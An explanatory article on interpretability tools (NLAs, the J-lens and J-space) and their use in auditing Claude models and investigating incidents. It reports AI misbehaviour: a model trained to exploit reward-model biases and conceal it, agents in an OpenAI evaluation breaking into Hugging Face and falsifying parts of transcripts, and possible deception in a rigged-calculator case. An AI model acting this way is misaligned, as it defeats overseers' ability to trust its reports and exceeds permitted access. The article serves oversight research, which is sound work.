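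Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that a claim is reliable. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were right more often than isolated ones. Deleting true claims from a description also worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this effect was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. False claims didn't become rarer with more training. These results concern claims about the input text, and the same patterns may not hold for claims about reasoning.

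NLAs also did fairly well in a test with a known answer. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in the model that scored its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. AI auditors without access to the training data found the underlying motive in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA, and in less than 3% with other tools. The choice of layer was critical. NLAs that read a layer just before the middle of the network produced descriptions that mentioned the scoring model, while those that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits, so an auditor using only the later layer could have missed the motive that connected them.

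NLAs currently require too much computation for live monitoring. Each reading takes about 500 tokens of generated text, so reading every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. They are better suited to suggesting hypotheses that researchers then test in other ways.

### The J-lens and the J-space

The J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to interpret neurons, is much cheaper. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to find what a model is in a position to say, whether or not it says it. They measured how a small change to the stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ would affect the final layer at that token and every later one, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

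$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\quad t'\ge t,\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that normally turns the final stream into scores for words, and norm is the rescaling step before it. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. The method gives a direction for every word in the vocabulary at every layer, and a ranked list of words for any activation. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

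Only about 25 of these directions are usually active at once. The J-space is the set of activations that a small number of these directions can produce. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know whether that small share has a special role.

#### Swapping one word's direction for another's

Their main intervention swaps the strengths of two directions and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If an activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap makes it 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and the model's answer changes from 8 legs to 6. On 50 questions with one unstated step like this, the swap produced the answer that fit the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

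To test whether the "ant" direction simply contains a little of the word "six", the researchers also swapped the answers' own directions. Swaps of the "spider" type took effect about 17% earlier in the network than these answer swaps, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number.

In a harder test, the researchers found each unstated concept by a difference of means instead of the J-lens. Only 10–15% of the variation in the resulting direction lay in the J-space. Swapping that part changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest changed it in 28%, but in only 6% when the researchers held the J-space part at its original value. Most of what a recording finds here therefore has little effect on the answer.

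#### Present, used, or both

Two further experiments distinguish a concept's presence in the J-lens from the model's use of it. In one, the model read passages in languages such as Spanish and did several tasks, with and without "Spanish" swapped for, say, "French". In the other, the tasks depended on a passage's line length, and the swap replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties.

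| Task | Language or length in the J-lens? | Does the answer follow the swap? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Yes | Yes |
| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Hardly ever |
| State the length of the lines | Yes | Yes |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes | Yes |
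| Continue the passage with fitting line breaks | No | No |

An alarm based on the "Spanish" representation would be right in all four language tasks, but a repair that changed it would work in only two, because the model can write Spanish without relying on that representation. The last row shows that the J-lens can miss information the model has. The model broke its lines at about the right length, so it must have had information about the length, yet no number appeared in the J-lens. The samples were small (eight and eleven passages), but the contrasts were large.

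The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, apart from those for words the model was about to say. Scores for judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions barely changed. Accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero when the removal covered enough layers. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less if the model could write out its working, so the J-space seems to hold some of the working a model would otherwise write down. If so, it is a sensible place to look for a model's reasoning as models write less of it down.

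In safety tests, the J-lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing the directions for those words could bring out new malicious behaviour. This is stronger evidence than a count of NLA descriptions because it shows that the representations can affect the model's behaviour during a test.

The J-lens covers only concepts that match a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some of the tokens in the average contribute very noisy gradients. Their improved version, the J++ lens, mostly discards these and more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. The original lens may therefore fail to show a concept that is present in the network.

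#### The comparison with the brain's global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues named the J-space's supposed role after global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel without our awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which makes it available to all these processes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the control of breathing as an example of an unconscious process and planning where to go shopping as an example of a conscious one.

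The argument for the comparison is mostly about function. Besides supporting reports and unstated reasoning, the J-space responds to instructions. When the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, "orange" and "lemon" appeared in the J-lens. The same contents can also serve several purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent all at once. Swaps worked less well across a wider range of subjects. Only 76 of 192 gave the expected answer, or 101 at double strength.

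The architecture fits workspace theory less well. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that transformers have no obviously separate input processors, and that information passes through the layers once, whereas in the brain it circulates in loops. In the neuronal version of the theory, information enters the workspace in a sudden, all-or-nothing "ignition". When given a blend of two countries' embeddings, the model settled sharply on one country in its middle layers, but the researchers say it is unclear whether this mirrors ignition.

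Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, find several close similarities in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). On their theory, being conscious of something just means that it has entered the workspace, so a machine could in principle be conscious. They require that information be available for flexible use throughout the system, and that the system be able to gather information about itself and reason with it. Anyone who thinks consciousness involves more than this can accept all the experimental results and still reject the conclusion. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience, though Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) notes that their paper uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times.

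In one experiment, Claude described its own "stream of consciousness" in flatter, more mechanical language with part of its J-space removed. It did the same when describing how a person would feel on opening an unexpected letter. The J-space apparently supports writing about experience in general, so the result probably doesn't bear on whether Claude has experiences.

*J-Space* (2026), a sceptical explainer, questions how much is new, since Anthropic had already traced hidden reasoning steps and planned rhymes in an earlier model. That work showed that models reason in ways they don't write down. The newer claim is that many kinds of unwritten reasoning pass through one small, readable set of directions. The evidence for this comes from the swaps and does not depend on the comparison with the brain.

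### What internal readings add to a transcript

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, and Anthropic's investigation of this shows how readings can lead to a cause. In one transcript, the model replied in Russian to an English message that mentioned vodka. From the text alone, the mention of vodka would seem an obvious cause.

The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" had appeared. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to treat faint cues as evidence of the user's "real" native language. This led the researchers to search the training data for examples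 in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found some.

The readings added the timing and a hypothesis, and the search of the data confirmed the hypothesis. Only training a model without the faulty examples would fully establish that they caused the problem. But the likely repair was to fix the data, which didn't require knowing which neurons or layers produced the Russian.

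In a second case from the same audit, the readings provide weaker evidence. The researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The transcript doesn't show whether it had overlooked the calculator's answer or meant to mislead the user. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and a separate method that traces the influence of autoencoder features supported this. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch without planning to deceive. That conclusion depends partly on the absence of such references at earlier tokens, but in the blackmail test the NLA's descriptions omitted a suspicion even right next to where the model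 had written it down.

Investigators of larger incidents have sometimes had no activation readings. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to Henry, METR, an independent evaluator, and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions its activations.

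Activations don't have to be saved at the time, because anyone with the model's weights can recompute them by running the transcript through it again. Generating 50 NLA readings for each of 1,300 transcripts would take about 33 million tokens, which is affordable for a large developer. But rerunning a falsified passage would give the activations for the false text, so investigators would first need an intact record of what the model had read and written. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has since put significant effort into investigating incidents, including several involving cybersecurity and one during AISI's testing.
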